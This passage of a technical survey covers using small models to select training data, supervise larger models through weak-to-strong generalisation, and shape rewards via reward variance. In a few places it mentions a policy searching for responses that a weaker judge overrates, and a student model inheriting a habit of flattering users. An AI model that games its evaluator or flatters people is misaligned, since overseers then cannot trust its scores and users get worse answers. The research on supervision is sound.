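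This is good evidence for models with up to 1 billion weights. Frontier models are far larger, and the experiment doesn't show whether the order holds at their size.

The OPUS experiments may show another reversal, this time between optimisers. One of the filters tested was QuRating, a model trained on GPT-3.5's judgements of text quality. With the Muon optimiser, GPT-2 XL scored 0.4 points higher when trained on text selected by QuRating than on random text, but with AdamW it scored 1.7 points lower. Some of this could be variation between runs, but a filter's value may depend on training settings unrelated to the text.

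### Choosing data while the run is under way

*BLISS* (Hao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses two small models to select documents afresh between rounds of training, so the selection can change as the large model learns, unlike a mixture chosen in advance. A *score model* gives each document a weight, and a proxy model trains for a few steps on the weighted documents. The researchers then measure the proxy model's loss on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word depends on the broader context. They differentiate that loss back through the proxy model's training to find which documents should have had more weight, and update the score model accordingly. This is *bilevel optimisation*, because one training problem is nested inside another. In most of the experiments, a KL penalty also keeps the proxy model's predictions close to the large model's.

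After 3,000 updates, the score model rates all the documents available for that round, and the large model trains on the top 20%. For a large model with 1 billion weights, selection added about 10% to the compute, mostly for running the score model over the corpus.

That target model averaged 47.9% on nine benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for random selection and 47.5% for MATES, an earlier method that measures how a training step on each sampled document changes the large model's loss. Across four settings, BLISS beat MATES by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.4 points. The smaller gains probably mean little, because in the setting with the largest gain, MATES led by 0.7 points after the first round, when both models had trained only on random data.

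Hao and colleagues also checked whether the proxy model leads to the same choice of data as the target model itself. They learned weights for seven domains twice, once with a 134-million-parameter proxy and once with the 300-million-parameter target in its place. The two sets of weights changed in similar ways in most domains. Targets trained on the two mixtures ended with similar test losses, and both did clearly better than targets trained on randomly selected data.

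This supports the method, but the paper shows the agreement only as curves and gives no number for how much the two versions differed. The proxy model was nearly half the size of the target, and the test covered only seven domain weights. In the main experiments, BLISS scores individual documents with models up to 13 times smaller than the target, which is a harder problem. Making the proxy model larger gave no clear benefit. For a target with 410 million parameters, the average was 44.7% with a 31-million-parameter proxy and 44.1% with a 160-million-parameter one.

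OPUS selects data at every training step, but the large model computes the scores itself. At each step, Wang and colleagues take a buffer of candidate sequences, 32 in the GPT-2 runs, and estimate how much training on each would lower the loss on a fixed pool of text. The score of candidate $z$ is

$$U_z \approx \eta\,\langle u_z, g\rangle - \eta^2\,\langle u_z, G\rangle.$$

Here $u_z$ is the candidate's gradient after the optimiser has rescaled it, $g$ is the gradient on the pool, and $G$ is the sum of $u$ over the candidates already chosen for this step. The angle brackets denote a dot product, which is large when two directions agree. The first term therefore favours candidates that would help on the pool, and the second penalises near-duplicates of those already in the batch. The method then samples candidates at random, giving higher scores a greater chance, because always taking the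 top candidates would amplify errors in $g$. Scoring uses only the first 512 tokens of each sequence and compresses the gradients heavily, so it adds 4.7% to the compute.

A small model does influence the result by determining the pool. A frozen text encoder compares corpus documents with validation questions from the benchmarks, and the 30 million tokens that match most closely become the pool. Every selection during the run then favours text that helps on those documents.

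Choi and colleagues use a small model to predict the order in which a larger model's skills will lag. They set a minimum level for each of five skills from bAbI, a collection of simple synthetic reasoning tasks. While a model with 70 million weights trains, a controller shifts the next round's data towards the skills furthest below their minimum, and the researchers record the sequence of mixtures. The larger model, which has 12 billion weights, first trains for three rounds on equal shares of data for the five skills. The researchers then match its progress to a point in the small model's training, and it follows the recorded sequence from there.

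Across eight runs, the large model needed 39.4% fewer tokens in total to reach all five minimums than it did with equal shares, or 37.6% fewer after counting the small model's training. The average saving per run was 30.9%, with a 95% interval of 4.6% to 50.9%. The order of the mixtures seems to matter, because in a similar experiment on subjects from the knowledge benchmark MMLU, reversing the sequence or replacing it with its average mixture removed most of the benefit.

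But running the controller directly on the large model also saved 39.4%, so the small model's sequence worked only about as well as reacting to the large model's own losses. The eight runs were also tiny, using about 500,000 training tokens in total, compared with 25 billion in one of the main BLISS runs.

### Choosing instruction data by similarity

After pretraining, developers fine-tune models on instructions paired with good responses. If they care about one task, they can look for training examples that resemble it. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) compared three measures of resemblance. One came from GTR-T5, a sentence encoder much smaller than Llama 2 7B, the model being fine-tuned. Another used Llama 2 7B's internal activations, and the third used its gradients.

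For each measure, Nayak and colleagues sorted the candidate examples into ten groups by distance from a few sample questions, and trained Llama on 500 examples from each group. With a good measure, the nearest examples should give the lowest loss on the sample questions. Only the gradients did this consistently. The encoder's distances were only weakly related to the loss, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, its farthest group gave the lowest loss. When they selected larger training sets, up to 10,000 examples, those selected with the encoder sometimes led to a higher loss than random ones.

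The encoder's size is probably not the main reason, because the activations of the 7-billion-weight target had much the same problem. Text can resemble a question in topic or wording without teaching the model how to answer it, whereas a gradient describes what training on the text would change. Gradients take more computation because they require a forward and a backward pass over every candidate.

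On four of the five tasks, the encoder's nearest group led to higher scores than the gradients' nearest group, even though its loss on the sample questions was much higher. With another pool of instructions, the encoder and the activations matched or beat the gradients on task scores. A low loss on sample questions therefore doesn't reliably predict performance, even when the questions come from the task the developer cares about.

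### Selection aimed at a benchmark

Most of these methods need some text that defines success, and the selection can fit that text too closely. If a developer picks documents that help with benchmark-like questions, the benchmark score may rise without an equal gain elsewhere, even if no test question enters the training data. DoReMi has less of this risk because it uses no downstream task to set its weights. The low learning rate that makes small runs more consistent may increase the risk. A small model trained that way hardly changes, so its ranking of the recipes mostly reflects how closely each one resembles the validation text.

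OPUS is especially at risk of narrow specialisation because its pool comes from a search for benchmark-like documents. Wang and colleagues tested for this. When they trained GPT-2 XL on FineWeb with Muon, OPUS averaged 41.75% on the ten benchmarks behind the pool, and random selection averaged 40.29%. On six other benchmarks, OPUS averaged 40.07% and random selection 38.09%, with OPUS ahead on all six. In a separate test on FineWeb-Edu, the OPUS model also had the best average predictions on held-out text from ten subject areas. These results are evidence against narrow specialisation, but the additional benchmarks are mostly short multiple-choice tests like the original ten, so they could miss a decline in something like coding or work with long documents.

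About four fifths of the gain on the original ten benchmarks comes from WSC, a two-option test of what a pronoun refers to, where accuracy rose from 36.54% to 48.08%. Both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model may have changed which option it favours without understanding pronouns any better. The average gain on the other nine benchmarks is 0.34 points. The results for the smaller GPT-2 Large are stronger evidence for the method. With AdamW, it gained 2.1 points over random selection, and scores rose on nine of the ten benchmarks.

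BLISS selects documents using LAMBADA as the validation set and reports results on nine other benchmarks, so its main evaluation tests transfer. For the target model with 1 billion weights, the largest gain over random selection was 4.0 points on HellaSwag, which, like LAMBADA, tests how well a model continues a passage. Scores fell on three of the nine benchmarks, though by no more than about one standard error each. This pattern would be consistent with selection favouring skills close to the validation text, but the declines are too small to establish that. When Hao and colleagues combined four validation sets, the target model with 410 million weights averaged 44.1%, slightly below the 44.7% it averaged with LAMBADA alone.

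## Training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels

Small models can also label the data that a large model learns from. For example, a classifier with 1 billion weights might label thousands of answers as harmful or harmless, and a model with 7 billion weights would then learn to predict those labels. Researchers call the target model the *student* and the model that labels its data the *supervisor*. If the supervisor gets 15% of the labels wrong, a student that reproduced those labels perfectly would be wrong on the same 15%. But students are often more accurate than their supervisors, an effect called *weak-to-strong generalisation*.

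### The OpenAI experiment of 2023

The name comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI. To simulate people supervising a superhuman model, they had a small model supervise a large one. Each test took three training runs:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the supervisor.
2. Let the supervisor label new examples, and train the large model on those labels. This is the student.
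3. Train another copy of the large model on the correct labels for the same examples. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) compares the three:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) repeated one of the OpenAI tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The supervisor, a 2012 image classifier called AlexNet, got 54.90% of the test images right. The student, a much stronger vision model called DINO, got 66.83% right after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.49% after training on correct labels. The PGR is therefore (66.83 − 54.90) / (74.49 − 54.90) = 11.93 / 19.59, or about 61%.

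A PGR of 0 means the student only matched its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it did worse. The number is hard to interpret when the gap is small. In Jeon and colleagues' test on medical exam questions, the supervisor scored 25.7% and the ceiling was 27.6%. A student that scored 26.5% beat the supervisor by 0.8 points, which was 42% of the gap.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. On 22 language classification tasks, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered around half of the gap. On chess puzzles, which require finding the best move, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student, but close to none of it with the smallest supervisors. The third task was to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer, which is what a reward model does. Students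 recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task, and rarely more than 20%. This result is discouraging for anyone who wants to use weak models to train evaluators for strong ones.

The team got better results on the language tasks by adding an *auxiliary confidence loss*, which rewards the student for sticking to its own confident answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(\text{student}, \text{supervisor's label}) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(\text{student}, \text{student's own answer}).$$

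CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and the student's own answer is its prediction rounded to yes or no. Suppose the student predicts that a response is harmful and the supervisor labels it harmless. Without the extra term, the loss is lowest when the student gives "harmful" a probability of 0%. With $\alpha = 0.75$, it is lowest at 75%, so the student's prediction can remain "harmful". The extra term raised recovery to nearly 80% for the largest gap between supervisor and student. But none of the team's methods worked consistently on all three kinds of task, and the confidence loss also strengthens any confident mistakes the student already makes.

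### Why the student doesn't copy every error

A stronger model can become more accurate than the weaker model that labeled its training data if the correct labels follow a pattern that is easy for it to learn and the wrong ones don't. Pretraining makes this more likely. If the stronger model already represents the difference between a harmful answer and a harmless one, the labels only have to indicate that it should use that difference. It has to learn scattered errors as exceptions, which usually takes longer.

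In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) proved a version of this for a small two-layer network. Their synthetic data has features that are easy to recognise and features that are harder, which they compare to a dog's face and its tail. Some examples contain only easy features, some only hard ones, and some both. The supervisor is a linear model, which can't use the hard features because each one comes in two opposite forms that cancel out. It is almost always right on examples that contain an easy feature, and it guesses on the rest.

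In one experiment, 40% of the examples had only easy features, 30% had both easy and hard features, and 30% had only hard ones. The supervisor should be right on the 70% with easy features and, by guessing, on half of the rest, for an expected accuracy of 85%. Its measured accuracy was 85.1%. Out of 10,000 examples, about 6,000 contain a hard feature. The supervisor labels about 4,500 of these correctly, including all 3,000 that also have an easy feature, and about 1,500 wrongly. Because most of these labels are correct, the student can learn what the hard feature means and apply it to the examples on which the supervisor guessed.

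Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, at some point early in training the student predicts the true label of every training example, including those the supervisor labeled incorrectly. In the experiment with 20,000 examples, test accuracy was close to perfect at this point.

The student's accuracy then fell. Each example's effect on the weights is proportional to one minus the probability the student gives its label. If the student gives the true answer a probability of 99% everywhere, 8,500 correct labels have a total effect of 85, while 1,500 wrong labels have an opposing effect of 1,485. Further training therefore mostly teaches the student the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw something similar on reward modelling and some of the language tasks, where stopping early helped. A developer without correct labels may struggle to tell when to stop, because the loss on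 the supervisor's labels keeps improving.

The student also did poorly with too little data. With 75 examples, it memorised the labels and ended up about as accurate as the supervisor. An experiment with modified images of handwritten digits showed a similar pattern. The student was 1.4 points worse than its supervisor with 500 examples, 2.4 points better with 1,000, and only 0.7 points better with 2,500. The evidence for the later decline is weak, because the student's accuracy varied by one to four points between runs and there were only five runs at each data size.

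### When the gain equals the disagreement

The student has to disagree with its supervisor to beat it. Under certain assumptions the size of the gain is exactly the size of the disagreement. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, credit this result to Charikar and colleagues. Let $f$ be the true value for an example, $g$ the supervisor's label and $s$ the student's prediction. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(g-f)^2\big]}_{\text{supervisor's error}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(s-f)^2\big]}_{\text{student's error}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(g-s)^2\big]}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

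The equation holds if the student is a weighted sum of fixed features, fits the supervisor's labels as closely as those features allow, has unlimited data, and could represent $f$ exactly. The proof splits the supervisor's error, $g - f$, into a part that the student's features can represent and a part at right angles to all of them. The student can learn only the first part, so its prediction $s$ is $f$ plus that part, and the second part is $g - s$. Because the two parts are at right angles, their squares add up to the supervisor's squared error, as in Pythagoras' theorem.

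If the supervisor's error is 5 and the student can represent 1 of it, the student copies that 1 and improves on the supervisor by 4. If the student can represent all 5, it copies the whole error and does not improve on the supervisor. A small set of features can't represent most random noise, so the student filters it out, but it can fully represent some systematic errors. For example, if a supervisor always prefers the longer answer, the student will probably learn that preference, since length is easy for a language model to represent.

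Developers can compare the student with its supervisor without correct labels, but this comparison does not always measure the gain, because the equation fails when the student's features cannot fully represent the true function. Li and Cai construct two cases with identical inputs, identical labels from the supervisors and identical students. The disagreement between the first supervisor and its student is 1 in both cases, but the student's error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in one and 3 lower in the other. Developers could not distinguish the two cases with any amount of unlabelled data.

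Burns and colleagues wrote that their experiment could be too optimistic, partly because future models may imitate their supervisors' errors more easily. A very capable model that has read a great deal of human writing may predict human mistakes well, so people's errors may be easier for it to copy than a small model's errors were for GPT-4. They also pointed out that GPT-4's pretraining text probably included examples of people doing tasks like the test tasks, whereas a superhuman model would have to show abilities that appear nowhere in its training text.

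### How much pretraining the student needs

If the effect depends on what the student already represents, it should be missing early in pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. It used 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, two open models. Supervisors with about 1 billion weights labelled which of two responses was more helpful or more harmless, and each checkpoint learned from these labels.

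The early checkpoints did worse than their supervisors, but later ones did better, and accuracy eventually levelled off and fluctuated. Yao and colleagues give the first 15 Pythia checkpoints as an example of those that did worse. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints very often at the start, so the fifteenth comes only about 3% of the way through pretraining. For Pythia, the result is reassuring in practice, because nobody would normally use such an early checkpoint as a student.

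Checkpoints did better as students when a linear probe could read the relevant concept from their activations. On the harmlessness data, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in student performance between Pythia checkpoints and was a better predictor than pretraining loss. The student in these experiments was also a linear layer on top of a frozen checkpoint, so the probe and the student measured nearly the same thing with different labels, which makes the result less surprising.

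The paper calls pretraining "fundamentally necessary" for the effect, but its proof covers only one kind of hard concept, which a student starting from random weights fails to learn even from correct labels. The proof also models pretraining as finding the main direction of variation in the data. Oh and colleagues studied a network that starts from random weights and still beats its supervisor, so pretraining isn't required in general, though it is probably what makes the effect work for language models on realistic tasks.

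The proof also bounds the student's squared distance from the true solution. After long training, this bound levels off at a value that includes $2\phi^2/\mu^2$, where $\phi$ measures the supervisor's systematic bias and $\mu$ measures how strongly the correct solution attracts the student. Doubling the bias quadruples this term, and more training on the same supervisor's labels doesn't remove it.

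### Students that do worse than their supervisors

In the tests so far, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data that it had trained on. Jeon and colleagues instead trained AlexNet on ordinary ImageNet photographs and used it to label versions with added blur, noise, fog and other corruptions. On 11 of the 19 corruptions, the student ended up less accurate than AlexNet.

They also used three datasets in which the change arises naturally. In each of them the supervisor labelled images from a setting it hadn't seen, and the student was tested on that new setting:

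| Dataset | Change | Supervisor | Student | RAVEN, 3 supervisors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | New camera locations | 43.83% | 46.82% | 52.79% | 94.76% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | New hospital | 66.90% | 67.83% | 73.67% | 97.93% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | New time period | 26.18% | 25.68% | 29.46% | 59.72% |

The average PGR was 1.8%, compared with about 61% on ordinary ImageNet. The high ceilings show that the student learns the new data well from correct labels, so inability to do the task doesn't explain the low PGR. More likely, the supervisor makes consistent errors in an unfamiliar setting, such as labeling most foggy pictures as the same few categories, and the student can learn that pattern. Jeon and colleagues don't test this directly. The confidence loss made the FMoW result slightly worse, at 24.75%.

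Text was less affected. When a Llama model with 1 billion weights rated Amazon reviews by people whose reviews it hadn't seen in training, its 8-billion-weight student still beat it and recovered 11% of the gap, compared with 31% for familiar reviewers.

RAVEN, the method in the table, uses several supervisors that differ only in their random starting weights. The student trains on a weighted average of their predictions, and the weights are learned along with the student:

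$$\min_{\text{student},\,\theta}\;\; \text{CE}\Big(s(x),\; \sum_i \theta_i\, g_i(x)\Big), \qquad \sum_i \theta_i = 1.$$

Training could easily lower this loss by putting all the weight on whichever supervisor happens to agree with the untrained student. To prevent this, the student first trains with equal weights on examples where all the supervisors agree. In most runs, the most accurate supervisor then received the largest weight, although training used no correct labels.

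RAVEN raised the average PGR on the three image datasets to 16%. Averaging three supervisors with equal weights already gave 10%, so more than half of the improvement came from averaging, which does not remove errors that all the supervisors share. Even with RAVEN, the students did not recover 84% of the gap.

### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

Li and Cai argue that the most accurate of several possible supervisors can be the wrong choice, because the student inherits only the errors it can represent. Suppose that supervisor A has a squared error of 3, all of which the student can represent, and supervisor B has a squared error of 5, of which the student can represent only 1. The student ends up with an error of 3 if it is trained on A's labels and 1 if it is trained on B's.

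The same applies to averaging A's and B's labels. If their errors are uncorrelated, both overall and in the part the student can represent, the most accurate average gives A a weight of 0.625 and B a weight of 0.375. A student trained on that average has an error of 0.625² × 3 + 0.375² × 1 = 1.31, which is worse than the error of 1 from using B alone. The best weights for the student are 0.25 and 0.75, which reduce its error to 0.75. Li and Cai prove that using the wrong weights can increase the excess error by an arbitrarily large multiple of the best achievable excess error.

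In general, unlabelled data isn't enough to find the right weights. In the pair of indistinguishable cases described earlier, the best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one case and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other. RAVEN's success must therefore depend on some property of its datasets. Perhaps the accurate labels were also the easiest for the student to fit.

A few correct labels can be enough to choose how to weight the supervisors. With $m$ supervisors and $n$ correct labels, the expected loss from choosing imperfect weights is at most $v^2(m-1)/n$, where $v^2$ is a bound on the average squared label. For five supervisors, 400 correct labels and $v^2 = 1$, the bound is 0.01. It grows with the number of supervisors but doesn't depend on the size of the student, so the method would be practical for a large model if the result carries over.

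The theory may not apply to full fine-tuning of a language model, which is not linear in the labels. It covers squared error and students that are linear in the labels, such as a new final layer on a frozen network. All the experiments are synthetic. In one of them, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly and 0.34 when they had structure. Li and Cai leave open how often real supervisors make structured errors. In reinforcement learning, accuracy is an incomplete guide for another reason: an evaluator also has to give different scores to the responses that the policy writes.

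### A 125-million-weight model as the labeller

An older experiment seemed to show that the supervisor's size hardly matters. Tao and Li (2024, *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*) split a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses into two parts. They trained OPT-125M, a model with 125 million weights, on the human labels in the first part. They then used it to label the preferred response in each pair of the second part, and trained larger models, with up to 13 billion weights, on those labels using DPO. For comparison, they trained identical models on the human labels for the same pairs.

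The models trained on OPT-125M's labels scored about as high as those trained on human labels, and sometimes higher. OPT-125M had itself learned from human feedback, so the method reduces the amount of human feedback needed but still depends on it. Results were close even when people had labelled just a sixteenth of the data. OPT-125M was also a better labeller than GPT-4, though GPT-4 was only prompted and had not been trained on these preferences.

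The evaluation doesn't support a strong conclusion. The main gold-standard measure was another learned reward model. In a second check, GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, and each kind of model won about half the time. A sample that small has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the check could miss a real difference of several points.

OPT-125M agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Tao and Li also trained a 1.3-billion-weight student only on the pairs where OPT-125M contradicted people:

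| Training labels | Gold reward | Gain over the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| All of OPT-125M's labels | 4.84 | +2.61 |
| Only those that match human labels | 4.78 | +2.56 |
| Only those that contradict human labels | 4.01 | +1.79 |

Training on labels that always contradicted the human ones still gave 69% of the full gain. Tao and Li attribute this to the poor quality of the human labels, and note that the gold reward model scored OPT-125M's choice higher in 44.3% of the disagreements. But it scored the human choice higher in the other 55.7%. A simpler explanation is that the gain was measured against a baseline with no fine-tuning. Before DPO, each student was trained to write the responses its labeller had chosen, and practice at writing chatbot responses of any kind would probably raise the score a good deal. If so, the gold measure was not very sensitive to which response the labels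 preferred, and the close match with human feedback is weak evidence about the quality of OPT-125M's labels.

This also explains why the result is compatible with the poor reward-modelling result of Burns and colleagues. They measured how often a student predicted human choices, while Tao and Li measured what a student wrote. Tao and Li fairly object that human choices are too noisy to be a good test of accuracy, but their own measure hides differences between labels. Both experiments also used labels fixed in advance, so neither shows what happens when a policy can search for responses that a weaker judge overrates.

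### Copying the change instead of the labels

A small model can pass on more than a choice between two responses. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, use the change that preference training makes in a small model as the signal for a large one. They take a small model before and after DPO and compute how much likelier each response has become. As the derivation of DPO showed, the log of this ratio acts as an implied reward. The large model then trains to change its own probabilities in proportion:

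$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WSPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the response, $\pi_\theta$ is the large model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its frozen starting copy. If preference training made a response ten times more likely in the small model, the target with $\gamma = 1$ is to make it ten times more likely in the large model too. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the target is a factor of 100, and with $\gamma = 0.1$ it is a factor of 10 billion, or about 12% per token for a 200-token response. The method needs only single responses, not pairs. It works even on responses that people rejected, because the small model's change on each response determines how much the large model should raise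 or lower that response's probability.

Zhu and colleagues transferred the change from Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct to Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The large model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to difficult prompts, rose from 39.7% to 49.6%. Applying DPO directly to the large model left it at 39.3%. The small model had improved only from 2.4% to 4.0%, so the large one learned from the direction of the change, not from the quality of the small model's writing. An even smaller model, with 0.5 billion weights, didn't improve on the benchmark after DPO, but transferring its change raised the large model to 45.0%. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same.

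Zhu and colleagues say they can't explain why the large model gains so much more than the small one. The loss may be part of the reason. In a separate dialogue experiment, they used $\gamma = 0.1$, which multiplies the small model's change in log-probability by ten, and found that with $\gamma = 1$ the large model's alignment closely mirrored the small one's. The comparison with DPO may also make the method look better than it is, because DPO depends heavily on its settings and the team reports difficulty tuning it.

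The loss does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. If preference training taught the small model to write longer answers or flatter the user, the large model would learn the same habit, and a low $\gamma$ would exaggerate it. The experiments used only Qwen2 models, so it is unclear whether the method works between model families. The method also transferred preference training much better than instruction training. Using the whole difference between the base and instruct versions of the 1.5-billion-weight model raised the large base model's win rate on Arena-Hard only from 7.7% to 9.3%.

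## What information a score must carry

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of response pairs that it puts in the right order. But accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, and developers usually measure it on a fixed set of benchmark responses that may differ a lot from what the policy writes. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps matters, but only between responses that the policy is reasonably likely to write. A policy can therefore learn slowly from a very accurate reward model.

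### A worked example

Suppose a policy writes a good answer, a middling one and a poor one with equal probability. Evaluator A ranks them correctly but gives them almost the same score. Evaluator B ranks the poor answer above the middling one but gives the good answer a much higher score than the other two.

| Answer | True quality | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
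| Middling | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Good | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |

The policy has one adjustable number per answer, called a *logit*, and raising it makes the answer more likely. A plain policy-gradient step changes each logit in proportion to the answer's probability $\pi_i$ and to its score minus the average. If the step is small, average true quality changes by about

$$\Delta Q \approx \eta \sum_i \pi_i^2\,(q_i - \bar q)(r_i - \bar r),$$

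where $q_i$ is the true quality, $r_i$ the score, $\eta$ the learning rate, and the bars mark averages. The sum is 0.01/9 for A and 0.25/9 for B, so B raises true quality 25 times faster. B's mistake still has a cost, because an evaluator that returned the true quality would be twice as fast as B.

Dividing the scores by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, reverses the result. A's advantages become −1.22, 0 and +1.22, and B's become 0, −1.22 and +1.22. A is now twice as fast as B. But the division also magnifies noise. If every score contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, B is about three times as fast as A in a large group. The two are equally fast when the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.014, slightly more than the gap of 0.01 between A's neighbouring scores.

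### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this observation into a theorem. Their central quantity is the *reward variance*, which measures how widely the scores spread over the responses that the policy now writes:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

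Here $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses from the policy to the same prompt. In the example, the variance is 0.000067 for A and 0.167 for B.

The theorem puts a lower limit on the training time $t$ that average quality needs to rise by a fixed amount:

$$t \;\geq\; C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_x \operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

The variance is calculated under the starting policy $\pi_{\theta_0}$ and averaged over the training prompts. $C$ depends on the size of the rise, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the network. If the variance is a thousand times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer. The limit applies to any measure of quality, including the true one, and accuracy doesn't appear in it.

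Low variance makes the gradient small, but learning could still be fast if the gradient grew after the first few steps. Razin and colleagues prove that when the variance is low, the gradient can't grow quickly either. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps, and it covers the plain objective, without rescaling within each group of responses.

For any starting policy, they also construct two reward models. One orders every pair of responses correctly, but training with it takes arbitrarily long to raise true quality. The other orders almost every pair wrongly, but training with it raises true quality quickly. The accurate one gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate one gives a single good response a much higher score than all the others, so training moves towards that response, and the order of the rest hardly matters. Accuracy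 is not itself a disadvantage, since at almost any level of accuracy some reward models raise true quality quickly and others slowly. In best-of-n selection, which uses only the order, a perfectly accurate reward model is always best.

The best evaluator also depends on the policy. Suppose a problem has two good solutions, a proof by induction and a proof by contradiction, and each of two evaluators gives a high score to only one of them. A policy that sometimes writes the induction proof, but almost never the other, will learn quickly from the evaluator that rewards induction. It will learn slowly from the other evaluator, which gives nearly all of its responses the same low score. A policy that sometimes writes the proof by contradiction, but almost never the induction proof, will learn faster from the evaluator that rewards contradiction. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of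 this for policies that have a separate logit for every response.

### Testing variance against accuracy

To test the theory, they trained Pythia-2.8B, with ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the gold measure. They trained five proxy reward models on ArmoRM's preferences. The comparisons came partly from the policy's own responses and partly from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, in proportions that varied between the five. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's order but squeezed the scores together. They put all the scores on a common scale, because otherwise multiplying every score by 10 would multiply the variance by 100. The table shows three of the five proxies, the squeezed model and ArmoRM itself:

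| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the rise in the gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise best, with a correlation of 0.94. The squeezed model raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes, training on a proxy worked better than training on ArmoRM's own scores. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall.

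The evidence that variance matters more than accuracy is narrower than these correlations suggest. Among the five trained proxies, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so those five can't show which one matters. The evidence that distinguishes them comes from the squeezed model, which the researchers built to have low variance, and from ArmoRM itself.

A second experiment used four public reward models and several policies from the Pythia and Llama families. Which reward model raised the gold score most depended on the policy. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest benchmark score of the four, had the highest variance for every policy. Training on it raised its own score the most, but the gold score did not rise as much because the model was too inaccurate. A policy therefore moves faster when the reward model's variance is higher, but accuracy determines whether it moves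 in a useful direction.

Judges with similar benchmark scores can also produce very different results when used for training. *R-Align* (2026) compared two language-model judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had comparable accuracy on three benchmarks. Each supervised the training of a Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

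### Which errors matter

Accuracy counts every wrong ordering equally, although some are harmless. The simplest harmless error is adding the same constant to every score. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that this leaves the order unchanged.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found two other kinds of harmless error. If the evaluator scores a bad response incorrectly but still below the policy's average, training still makes that response less likely. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes also have little effect, because each response's influence on a training step is proportional to its probability. But this guarantee weakens exponentially with training time, and those responses can become common over a long run.

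An error can even help if it gives a mediocre answer a low score. Shang and colleagues use a case in which the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and every other answer −1. Suppose the policy writes the best answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 20% of the time and various bad answers the remaining 79%. The average reward is then −0.62. Each answer's logit changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best answer and 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer's logit rises so much faster that the probability of the best answer falls at first.

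If the evaluator wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, the average score is −0.98. Only the best answer then scores above average, so its probability rises from the start. With correct scores, the policy comes to write the mediocre answer almost every time, and its scores then vary so little that it takes very long to move on to the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the wrong score can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best answer is rare enough. The theory covers a single prompt, a simple kind of policy and exact gradients. The outcome also depends on how similar the answers are. If the mediocre answer shares features with the best one, learning it may not delay learning the best one.

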